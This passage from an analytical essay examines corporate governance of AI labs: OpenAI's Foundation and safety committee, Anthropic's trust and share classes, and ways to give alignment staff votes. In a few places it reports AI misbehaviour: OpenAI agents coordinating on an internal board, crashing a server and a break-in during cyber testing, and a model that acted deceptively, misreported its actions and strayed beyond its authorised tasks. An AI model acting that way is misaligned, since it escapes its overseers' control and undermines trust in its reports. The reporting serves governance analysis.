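The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received a 26 percent stake in the corporation, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation also has a warrant, which gives it the right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

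Critics thought the price was too low. Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit's old rights were worth more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The disagreement depends largely on how rich OpenAI becomes. Under the caps the nonprofit would have received $V-K$, and now it receives $0.26V$ plus whatever the warrant brings. Leaving out the warrant and any shares issued later, the old terms were better for the nonprofit only if

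$$V-K > 0.26V, \quad\text{or}\quad V > 1.35K$$

The Foundation therefore gains if OpenAI has ordinary success, where investors would never have reached their caps, but gives up part of the returns from the extreme success that OpenAI designed the caps for.

The Foundation's new stake in OpenAI, worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, also gives it a reason to want growth now. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by 5 percent, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion on paper, ten times the minimum it had planned to spend over the following year. Even a director with no shares might hesitate to delay a model, since the money could pay for medical research.

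### What the attorneys general required

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) says the company's charter must require directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Since the Foundation is a stockholder, directors should not consider its $10 billion either. This requirement is much stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance interests.

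A weakness of nonprofit control is that directors could approve a risky release even if they ignored investors' interests. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that this requires OpenAI to stay ahead of careless rivals. But OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles that the company must keep publishing, commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. It is unknown how directors in a close race would reconcile this commitment with a belief that OpenAI must stay ahead.

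The other main conditions give the Foundation legal control and California some warning of changes:

| Condition | What it provides | Where it is weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Special "Class N" shares | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | The Foundation's board can decide to give up the shares |
| Written approval | The company needs the Foundation's consent to change its mission, sell material assets or, with narrow exceptions, create new votes in director elections | Most of the directors who would ask for consent would also vote on it |
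| Safety approval | The Foundation's safety committee has "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions | The contract that contains the right is not public |
| Staff and resources | The company must supply what the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles disputes | The Foundation has to ask |
| Notice to California | The attorney general hears 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change of control or mission | Notice is not a veto |

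The Foundation's right to remove directors is not exclusive, so others may also be able to remove a director, but only the Foundation could choose the replacement. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the conversion, called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), but said it was still contrary to the charity's mission.

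Two public officials can act if OpenAI breaks its promises. California's attorney general has an agreement with OpenAI that neither side can end alone, and can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court. Users, employees and members of the public are not parties to that agreement. Delaware's attorney general issued a Statement of No Objection, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She also represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

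The Foundation could also enforce the safety committee's approval right, because it is a party to that contract. But if managers ignored the committee, the Foundation's board would have to sue a company that most of its members help direct. It could replace the company's board more quickly, but the two boards have mostly the same members.

That leaves the attorneys general as the most credible enforcers, but they depend on OpenAI for information. Senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI does not have to report each disagreement between the safety committee and management. California's attorney general showed a willingness to go to court by suing OpenAI over its safety record in November 2026, but a lawsuit filed after an incident is slow compared with a product launch.

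### A committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was at first a member, so he helped oversee his own decisions, but he left later that year. Zico Kolter, who runs the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies how to make models robust, became the chair. The other members were D'Angelo; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

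After the restructuring, the Safety and Security Committee became a committee of the Foundation, so the company's board can't abolish it. It can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the model has passed every test in OpenAI's safety framework. A committee that could only enforce the framework couldn't act on a danger the framework doesn't cover.

The committee's remit covers developing models as well as releasing them, which matters because the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing. However, OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security" actions, so outsiders cannot tell whether managers need the committee's approval to start a training run or connect an unreleased model to the internet, or only to launch a product.

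In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped develop RLHF, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

Christiano's appointment gives the committee a second member who can judge technical evidence on alignment for himself. New directors are rarely so critical of the industry. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term", and that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He hoped that OpenAI could lower the risk if it "rises to the occasion".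 Some safety researchers were disappointed by the appointment, arguing that an association with OpenAI makes people less candid about the company. Christiano asked the public to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

### What the committee gets to see

The committee hears about new models largely from the people it oversees. When OpenAI announced the committee's powers in 2024, it said company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members work for the chief executive, assesses the evidence first.

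Kolter has stronger rights than an ordinary outsider. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever the directors regularly receive, plus any extra safety material they get. These rights stop the company from telling its board about a danger while hiding it from him. They don't help if managers tell neither the board nor Kolter, or if managers haven't understood the danger themselves.

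Not For Private Gain (2026) could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the events that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. According to its timeline, OpenAI's agents began to communicate on an internal message board on 12 May 2026. On 27 June, incident responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its cyber tests three days later. The committee could have intervened in June only if someone had recognised that the problem was serious enough to report to it. OpenAI says the committee is now overseeing its investigation of the break-in.

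A committee with its own technical staff could look for such problems instead of waiting for a briefing. The Foundation is entitled to ask the company for staff, models and research tools at no cost, and its board decides what it reasonably needs. It could use that right to borrow engineers to read incident logs and rerun tests for the committee. But there is no public sign of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in September. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March, mostly to give out grants, and still had no chief executive.

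Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This accurately describes where safety researchers work. It would be more worrying if he meant that the company is also responsible for checking them, because the attorneys general gave that job to the Foundation.

### Two directors out of eleven

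Kolter and Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board and attend the company's board meetings without a vote. All the other Foundation directors are also directors of the company. The count has changed as OpenAI has added people:

| Date | Foundation directors | Also on the company's board | Foundation only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the restructuring | 8 | 7 | 1 (Kolter) |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 1 (Kolter) |
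| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 2 (Kolter and Christiano) |

If the Foundation had to choose between the committee and the company, Kolter and Christiano would need votes from four of the nine directors who sit on both boards to reach a majority of six out of eleven. The committee is better balanced because, if its other three members have stayed, two of its five members do not sit on both boards and need to persuade only one colleague to have a majority.

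Christiano's appointment may not fully satisfy California's condition. In the memorandum, OpenAI agreed that within a year "at least one current NFP director", besides the committee's chair, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano was not a director of the nonprofit (the "NFP") at the time. Read literally, the condition required someone already on both boards to leave the company's. OpenAI had described it the same way, writing that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving there exclusively. Christiano's appointment does fit the version in Delaware's announcement, which requires at least two Foundation directors to stay off the company's board. California may well be satisfied too, since the aim was evidently to have a second independent director, and someone who never joined the company's board is arguably more independent than someone who has just left it.

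Overlap between the two boards matters because a director's roles on them can conflict. A director may spend most of the company's board meetings on sales, hiring and fundraising, but must set those concerns aside when a safety question arises. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law interviewed by Stokel-Walker, thinks the settlement is stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals but says that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Directors on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties from the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers.

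Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Of the two appointed in July, David Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince runs the financial company BNY. Both firms are OpenAI customers and appear on its website. The conditions require most of the company's directors to be independent, meaning that they aren't managers or employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. The company's board decides which of its members meet that test.

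OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. The events of 2023 lend this some support. The old board was more independent of the business, but it complained that it didn't know what was going on there, and it misjudged how staff and investors would react. Directors who attend the company's meetings should be better informed on both counts. But they can attend without serving as company directors, as Kolter and Christiano already do as observers. If four more Foundation directors became observers instead of company directors, a majority of the Foundation's board would have no duty to the business.

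### Two formal requests for delay

Shortly after the restructuring, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever used its power, citing the confidentiality of its work, according to SecurityWeek. In May 2026 he testified at Musk's trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He added that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that it had met no resistance.

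Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee does more than read reports. He had some reason to present the committee as effective, because OpenAI's defence depended partly on showing that the charity still mattered, but he gave a specific number under oath. The informal delays may be as important as the formal ones. If managers must wait for the committee's final review, a director who is unsure can delay a launch by asking a question, which is easier than accusing the company of recklessness.

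Managers may not have resisted because they respect the committee, or because both requests were easy to grant, for example if they meant waiting a few days for a test that was nearly finished. Kolter spoke of requesting delays, while the memorandum allows the committee to require them, so his testimony doesn't show what would happen if management refused.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 was a far more expensive decision, and the public record shows no involvement by the committee. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks. Managers may have withdrawn the model because they expected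 the committee to block it, in which case the committee's power to halt releases influenced the decision without being used. They may equally have acted on their own judgement after a summer of incidents.

OpenAI could settle some of this in the annual public report that the attorneys general require. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose when and how the committee has used its authority and what staff the committee has. Kolter has not said publicly which two models the committee delayed, for how long, or what it wanted the company to fix.

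## Control by a trust and special shares at Anthropic

At Anthropic, a trust chooses most of the directors. Its trustees have no stake in the business and form a body separate from the board, whereas most directors of OpenAI's Foundation also sit on the board of the company that the Foundation controls. The trustees share control with Anthropic's seven co-founders. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, it gave the co-founders a special share that decides most other shareholder votes. They also have influence over one of the trust's four board seats.

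### How the Trust works

If investors choose all the directors, one who votes to hold back a profitable model may lose the seat, a risk that a director elected by someone else doesn't run. In 2023 Anthropic therefore created Class T, a special class of shares for the Trust to hold. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic said it wanted directors to have good reason to balance profit and mission at "key junctures", when its decisions would affect people far beyond the company.

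The Trust has places for five trustees, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its share pays nothing and the trustees cannot sell it, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The Trust would therefore lose no money if delaying a model cut Anthropic's share price by 5 percent, whereas OpenAI's Foundation would lose money from a similar fall in OpenAI's share price.

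*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Terms last a year, and trustees can renew them without limit. The simplest way to remove a trustee is therefore to let the term run out, which avoids a formal dismissal but also means that a trustee who annoys the others can lose the position within a year. One of the five places was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus.

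Under the 2023 design, Anthropic must also notify the Trust before certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. The trustees cannot block such an action themselves. But if they learn of a planned merger early enough, they can question the directors, or replace some of them, before the deal closes, after which new directors could do much less.

AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that the charter let the Trust elect two of five directors from July 2024 and three from November 2024. Since February 2026, the Trust has had the right to elect four of seven.

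The Trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but in early October 2026 it had elected only three of the six sitting directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on LessWrong. They were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The Trust's fourth seat was vacant. Other shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, its president; and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The charter let the chief executive break a tie between the two groups.

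### Five classes of shares

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve special voting rights for the co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic later priced its shares at $83, and trading began on 19 November. The company now has five classes of shares, set out in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

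| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share; together 49.9 percent of general votes | Full |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the seven co-founders formed (one share) | 50.1 percent of general votes | None |
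| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors; no general vote | None |

Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 percent, before slight dilution from extra shares sold in the public offering. Their Class N shares give them no general vote. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other technology companies bought another $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the offering. Zinner points out that suppliers have other forms of influence. Their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on some of its financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. There is no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to press Anthropic for faster releases, but Anthropic has reason to keep its suppliers content because it needs their chips.

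Anthropic justifies giving the founders control by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their control is meant to protect the mission from investors who might trade safety for quicker profits. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic also warned that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt its business and share price.

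But outside shareholders sometimes want more safety than managers do. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls through special shares. Activist shareholders raised concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings for years, and Meta resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns. Founder control blocks every kind of shareholder pressure, so its value for alignment depends on the founders' judgement.

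Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares the arrangement with the New York Times. The newspaper is the closest parallel to the Trust because special shares let its controlling family elect most of the directors. But the family profits when the newspaper does well, while Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company's success.

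### An ordinary shareholder vote

Suppose investors propose that Anthropic publish how much compute its alignment staff received each quarter. For simplicity, assume that every Class A share votes in favour, including the founders' own. Those shares carry 49.9 percent of the vote. Founder LLC has the other 50.1 percent, and the seven founders decide how it votes, with one vote each. If four of them are against the proposal, Founder LLC votes against it and it fails, even though three founders and every outside investor supported it.

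The same four people could defeat a proposal to cut safety testing. Dario Amodei cannot direct the share alone, because he has one vote in seven and needs three allies. This spreads power more widely than control by a single founder would. However, the seven left OpenAI together and have worked closely since, so they may often make the same mistakes.

Investors can't outvote the founders by buying more shares. If the Class A shares have $A$ votes in total, the Class F share has

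$$F=\frac{0.501}{0.499}A\approx 1.004A$$

When Class A shares have 10 billion votes, the single Class F share has about 10.04 billion. If Amazon sold its Class N shares to unrelated buyers, the shares would generally become Class A shares and gain votes. Class F votes would also rise, keeping the founders at 50.1 percent.

When the founders can't reach a majority, the investors' votes generally decide the outcome, if enough shares take part. Libnanews' *Who controls the votes after he enters the stock exchange?* explains that Founder LLC then splits its votes in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders. Suppose one founder has left, the other six split three to three, and Class A shareholders vote 70 to 30 in favour. Founder LLC also votes 70 to 30, so the proposal passes with 70 percent of all votes. Some decisions inside Founder LLC need more than a simple majority.

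### Electing a majority of the board

Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote, which elects three of the company's seven directors, so they can fill those seats themselves. Only the Trust votes for the other four, though the founders can still affect one of those elections.

According to Head Topics, the trustees elect three directors outright. They also nominate the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Head Topics expects the founders to control. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Zinner also reports that one of the Trust's seats requires extra approval. The trustees therefore have sole control of three seats, one short of a majority.

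Nasdaq, which lists Anthropic's shares, normally requires independent directors to oversee board nominations, which keeps executives out of the choice of directors. It exempts controlled companies, and Anthropic counts as one because the Trust can elect most of its board, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* explains.

The extra consent matters most if the trustees want to remove the chief executive. Only the board can do that, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. If the trustees concluded that Dario Amodei was ignoring a serious danger, they could replace their three directors with people who agreed with them, but they would still need a fourth vote. If the three directors elected by general vote supported Amodei, the seventh director would decide. The trustees can't replace that person unless the nominating committee agrees.

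Leaving the seventh seat empty would favour management, because a three-to-three vote would not dismiss Amodei. If the new charter kept the October rule, he could also break other ties. The nominating committee could keep the seat empty by refusing every candidate, but the founders can't fill it unless the trustees nominate someone. Both sides therefore have reason to choose someone the other trusts. That could produce an unusually independent director, or one who avoids taking sides.

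After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, worried investors and customers asked Anthropic whether the same thing could happen there. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, said it couldn't, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. A sudden dismissal is less likely at Anthropic than at OpenAI because Anthropic's trustees have to work through directors, who also owe duties to shareholders, but the same steps would slow a justified dismissal.

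The Trust also does not remove the pressures that defeated OpenAI's board. Anthropic's researchers could also threaten to leave, and a rival could offer them jobs. Anthropic would have more time than OpenAI had to survive such a crisis, because it raised about $117 billion from the share sales, by Zinner's estimate.

### Who can overrule the trustees

The 2023 design let shareholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if large enough majorities agreed. Anthropic called these provisions a "failsafe". The company was trying something new and wanted to be able to correct mistakes. It said the required majorities would rise as the Trust gained seats, because it expected to need fewer corrections with experience and expected the decisions to become more important.

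Under the charter that AI Lab Watch examined, shareholders had to reach a "Transfer Approval Threshold" to change the provisions on the Trust. One way to reach it, available until November 2025, required separate majorities of the founders' voting shares and of the preferred shares bought by early investors, among others, so founders needed investors' agreement to use this route.

Critics worried that investors could abolish a safeguard meant to restrain them. One commenter on a forum for effective altruists imagined an activist investor who would buy enough shares to overrule the trustees, install managers who cared only about profit, and sell once the price rose. Amazon and Google's large holdings added to the concern. The listing has largely addressed this takeover scenario, because the two companies' shares carry no general vote and nobody can buy a majority of general votes while the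 founders hold 50.1 percent.

By October 2026 the charter no longer let other shareholders overrule the Trust, according to loops. They could convert the Class T share into an ordinary one only with the Trust's consent and large majorities in several share classes. loops assumed that the trust agreement, a separate contract, contained some way to dissolve the Trust, but the agreement was not public.

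The arrangements changed again with the listing. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees join them. The Trust's share class would normally have its own vote, so they can't do this with their ordinary 50.1 percent and would need a separate procedure that allows it. Libnanews reports that the Class T arrangements do have their own conditions for amendment.

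Mowshowitz's reading would also explain why Anthropic created Class E. These employee shares have no financial value and vote only on certain limited matters, so a check on changes to the Trust would be an obvious use for them. But the filing's cover, which summarises each class, does not list those matters, nor does it specify how large a majority of employees the founders would need. His conclusion is plausible but not established.

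If he is right, an employee vote would partly replace the investors' votes in the earlier charter. This could protect the Trust better, because many people join Anthropic partly for its mission, and alignment staff would be among the voters. An investor who bought shares only for profit would have less reason to preserve the trustees' power.

Yet employees also own ordinary shares and options, and may feel loyal to the founders. About 91 percent of OpenAI's employees signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. A rule requiring 90 percent of employees to agree would not have protected that board if everyone who signed had voted the same way. The Trust would be most vulnerable in a similar crisis, with popular founders opposing trustees whom few employees had met.

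An employee vote would give the Trust more protection in ordinary times. Founders who considered the trustees inconvenient would have to ask thousands of employees for support and give reasons, and someone would probably leak the request. The trustees would also have time to make their case to the staff, which OpenAI's directors failed to do in 2023.

### When founders leave

The founders' power does not shrink in proportion to the number who leave. Founder LLC gives each continuing founder one vote, according to Financial Express. With five founders left, three could direct the Class F share, and with three left, two could. Two people could then decide the ordinary shareholder votes of a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

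If there are fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, at the end of which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The process takes at least 540 days, or about a year and a half. The share can also end in other ways, such as when Founder LLC dissolves.

The Trust would keep its right to elect directors if the Class T share were still in place. Class A shareholders would then decide general votes and elect the remaining directors. KSL reports that the board would also become staggered, so only some directors would face election each year. A hostile investor would therefore need more than one annual meeting to replace all the directors whom ordinary shareholders elect.

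Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. In practice the directors and a new chief executive would run it, but the trustees would no longer face a group that could outvote all other shareholders. Investors would also gain power, and might press the directors they elected to release models faster. The Trust would be the main obstacle, and whether the trustees would resist depends on who they are by then.

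### The trustees' independence and expertise

Anthropic's board, which the Trust was meant to hold to account, chose the first five trustees in 2023. The trustees now choose their successors, but they must tell the nominating committee in advance. The committee can object to a candidate, though the notice requirement alone doesn't let it block one. Trustees who want a good relationship with the company may still avoid candidates the founders dislike.

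The trustees have reasons to consult the company when they choose directors. Its executives may know that a candidate has a conflict of interest, and trustees who never spoke to them would choose badly. A rule could let sitting directors comment on a candidate's conflicts of interest but not on how strict the candidate would be about safety.

Another criticism is that few trustees know much about alignment. The original five included Christiano, but he left in 2024. Recent appointees come from other fields. In January 2026, Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, has also become a trustee. Mowshowitz describes the Trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

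The trustees choose directors rather than evaluate models, and Anthropic could argue that a judge or a central banker may be good at recognising people who can resist pressure. Bernanke also led the Federal Reserve, whose decisions often displeased investors. But someone has to judge whether a director would notice a weak safety argument. If neither the trustees nor the directors can recognise one, both depend on Anthropic's own staff to tell them when there is a problem. One trustee with experience in alignment research could at least tell the others what to ask.

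Outsiders have also had trouble checking the Trust's terms. When loops wrote in October 2026, the Trust did not have to publish any reports, and its agreement with the trustees was still private. Anthropic had instead described the terms in a 2023 post and through an article by Morley and colleagues. The prospectus has chapters on governance and the rights of each share class, and it is more credible than a blog post because a company can be sued for misleading investors. But resolving a dispute about what the agreement's wording allows requires the full text, not a summary.

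Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told reporters that the Trust can hold Anthropic accountable on safety only up to a point. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Her point applies to directors as well as trustees. Both can easily praise the mission while the company grows, and investors learn much more about them when safety requires giving up a large sale.

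### The safety committee and the record so far

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members include Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL. The Trust elected both, so its choices may affect safety most directly through this committee. Narasimhan's experience is relevant in one respect, because drug companies must show regulators that a product is safe before selling it. Neither man is an alignment researcher, while OpenAI's equivalent committee includes Christiano and Kolter.

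OpenAI's committee can also halt a release. The law professor Kevin Frazier found no such explicit power in Anthropic's prospectus, even for the full board. Anthropic's directors could still instruct or dismiss the chief executive, but they would need a majority. A committee that advises the directors may have influence long before a majority agrees to act, for instance by asking for another test and making executives explain a refusal.

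No known public account shows the trustees changing a decision about a model, a budget or a launch. Their publicly known actions are mostly appointments of directors and new trustees. Directors elected by the Trust may have encouraged the training delay that Amodei announced in November 2026, or he may have proposed it without pressure from them.

The lack of a public dispute is hard to interpret. Trustees who chose directors well might never need to replace one, and a chief executive might drop a risky plan because he expected the board to object. But there would also be no public dispute if the trustees were poorly informed or reluctant to offend the founders. The Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report. If the trustees did so and published the result, outsiders could tell these cases apart by comparing the reviewers' concerns with what Anthropic did next.

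## Ways to give alignment staff votes or vetoes

Anthropic's trustees and the directors of OpenAI's Foundation learn about new models mostly from people who work for the chief executive. Alignment staff often see the evidence first, but neither company has announced that it gives them, as a group, a vote or veto over models.

There are at least five ways to give alignment staff votes or vetoes, and most have appeared in published proposals, usually for employees in general. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests voting shares for employees, employee seats on the board, and a "golden share" that lets an outside body stop particular violations of the company's mission. In Brookings' *Researchers United*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI suggests that staff elect a director and form works councils, which are elected bodies that managers must consult. *What AI Labs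 Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) comes closest to a plan for safety staff in particular, proposing to protect them from dismissal and pay them from a separate fund. The table adapts these ideas to alignment staff and adds control by a founder.

| Design | What it can stop | What it cannot start | How others could undo it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A founder with an alignment background holds most of the votes | Almost anything, by replacing directors | Work that nobody else will fund or join | The founder changes their mind, sells, leaves or dies |
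| Alignment staff elect some of the directors | Nothing alone; any board decision with enough allies | Anything the other directors oppose | The majority settles matters before the meeting, or shareholders abolish the seats |
| Alignment staff hold a share class with extra votes | Charter changes, mergers and other matters that go to shareholders | A budget, an experiment or a launch | Managers hire more people outside the class or move allies into it |
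| Alignment staff must consent to named decisions | Those decisions | Any research at all | Managers give the decision another name or claim an emergency |
| Only independent directors can dismiss the safety chief | The chief's dismissal; a release only if the job includes a veto | Projects that need chips the executives control | Executives cut the chief's budget, staff or access |

Only a founder with most of the votes can start alignment work when the company's other leaders oppose it. A company that chose one of the other designs would still need a budget reserved for alignment work.

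### A founder who holds the votes

A founder who trained in alignment research and controls the shareholder vote could replace any director who refused to fund that research. Nobody would then have to persuade a board of bankers and software executives that a strange test result matters. At Anthropic, seven co-founders share this kind of control through the Class F share, so none of them can use it alone.

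Such control can protect spending that investors oppose, as it has at Meta. Mark Zuckerberg's special shares carry ten votes each and give him roughly 60 percent of the votes, though he owns less than 15 percent of the company. In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter, a shareholder, urged him to limit spending on virtual reality to $5 billion a year. Meta's virtual reality division lost almost $14 billion that year and more in each of the next two. A founder who cared about alignment could protect alignment research from impatient investors in the same way.

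But a founder can use these votes to protect whatever he favours at the time. By 2025 Zuckerberg had made superintelligence a priority and was offering some researchers enormous pay packages to join him. Shareholders who disliked the change could not outvote him, just as they could not when they were concerned about children's safety.

Elon Musk's record at xAI is a closer test, because he has warned about the dangers of AI for years. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That same month he incorporated xAI, which competes with those laboratories. xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had given up that status by May 2024. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, posted praise of Hitler. The next day xAI released a new model, Grok 4, without the safety report that its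 main rivals usually publish at launch, though it published one the following month.

Neither Zuckerberg nor Musk is an alignment researcher, so their companies can't show how one would behave with the same power. But Musk's case shows that a founder can sincerely fear AI and still run a company that joins the race. The race model predicts this, since a founder who distrusts his rivals has a strong reason to get ahead of them. Training in alignment research might make a founder better at recognising danger, but he would still have that reason to race.

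Another weakness is that the founder's special votes may pass to someone with no interest in alignment when the founder dies or sells. The company's charter could make the votes expire at that point, but then ordinary shareholders would take control.

### Seats on the board

A director elected by alignment staff would see the board's papers, question executives in person and have objections recorded in the minutes. On a board of seven, that director would need three allies to block a decision. Directors of Delaware companies also owe their duties to the company, not to the people who elected them, so the director could not simply vote as the staff wished.

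If the director were also an employee, they would be overseeing a chief executive who could decide their pay and promotion. Alignment staff could avoid this by electing someone from outside the company. Paul Christiano has a suitable background and sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation, but the Foundation appointed him, and OpenAI's alignment staff have no vote on whether he stays.

German workers have elected some of their companies' directors for decades. These directors sit on the supervisory board, which appoints, monitors and can dismiss the managers. Workers elect a third of the board in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees and half in larger ones, where shareholders can still break a tie.

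It is hard to tell what difference worker directors make, because companies that have them differ from other companies in many ways. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) addresses this problem by comparing German stock corporations founded in the two years before 10 August 1994 with those founded in the two years after. Until 1994, almost all German stock corporations, even small ones, had to give workers a third of the board seats. A new law ended this rule for smaller corporations founded on or after 10 August, but older ones had to keep their worker directors. The cutoff was a late political compromise, so founders had little chance to plan around it.

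Pay was 0.4 to 2.3 percent higher in the corporations with worker directors, depending on the calculation, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The main comparison ruled out an effect above 4 percent. Workers' share of the companies' income didn't rise.

Jäger and colleagues found that corporations with worker directors had, if anything, more buildings and equipment, and produced 2 to 8 percent more value per worker. This contradicts the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who predicted in 1979 that workers with power over a company would use up its assets and drive investors away.

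Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, describe similar findings elsewhere. In 1991, Finland gave workers a right to representation in companies with at least 150 employees. Wages rose slightly and productivity rose more. Finnish companies negotiate the form of representation with their workers, and it usually amounts to sharing information. Research on large French companies, where relations between workers and managers are more hostile, also found small effects. One reason Jäger and Schoefer give is that shareholders can nearly always outvote the worker directors. Another is that many European companies already consulted their workers informally.

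This evidence should reassure owners that a minority of elected seats need not deter investment. It is less encouraging for alignment staff, because the seats did little for workers' pay, the issue on which workers' and shareholders' interests most clearly conflict.

The comparison has limits. The German study measured wages, not the safety of products, and fewer than 7 percent of the newer corporations had reached 500 employees. The whole non-managerial workforce, not a group of specialists, elected the worker directors. Most German supervisory boards decide unanimously, so a persuasive director may have influence that never appears in a vote. Board members already know that workers want higher pay, whereas an alignment researcher could bring them evidence they had never seen and might therefore change more minds, though the German data can't show this.

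### How many votes alignment staff would need

A company could give employees shares with extra votes instead of board seats. According to the Collective Intelligence Project, the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave employees' shares ten times the votes of ordinary shares when it went public in 2021. The project expects Ginkgo's employees to gain control of the board over time. But giving such shares to all employees would do little for alignment staff, who are a small minority of the workforce.

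Suppose a company has 2,000 staff, of whom 200 work on alignment, and all 2,000 vote on a proposal to weaken the company's safety framework. With one vote each, the alignment staff hold 10 percent of the votes. If the proposal needs two-thirds to pass, they can block it only if at least 467 of the other 1,800 staff (about 26 percent) also vote against it.

The company could instead give each alignment employee $w$ votes and everyone else one. If there are $a$ alignment staff and $b$ others, the alignment staff's share of the votes is

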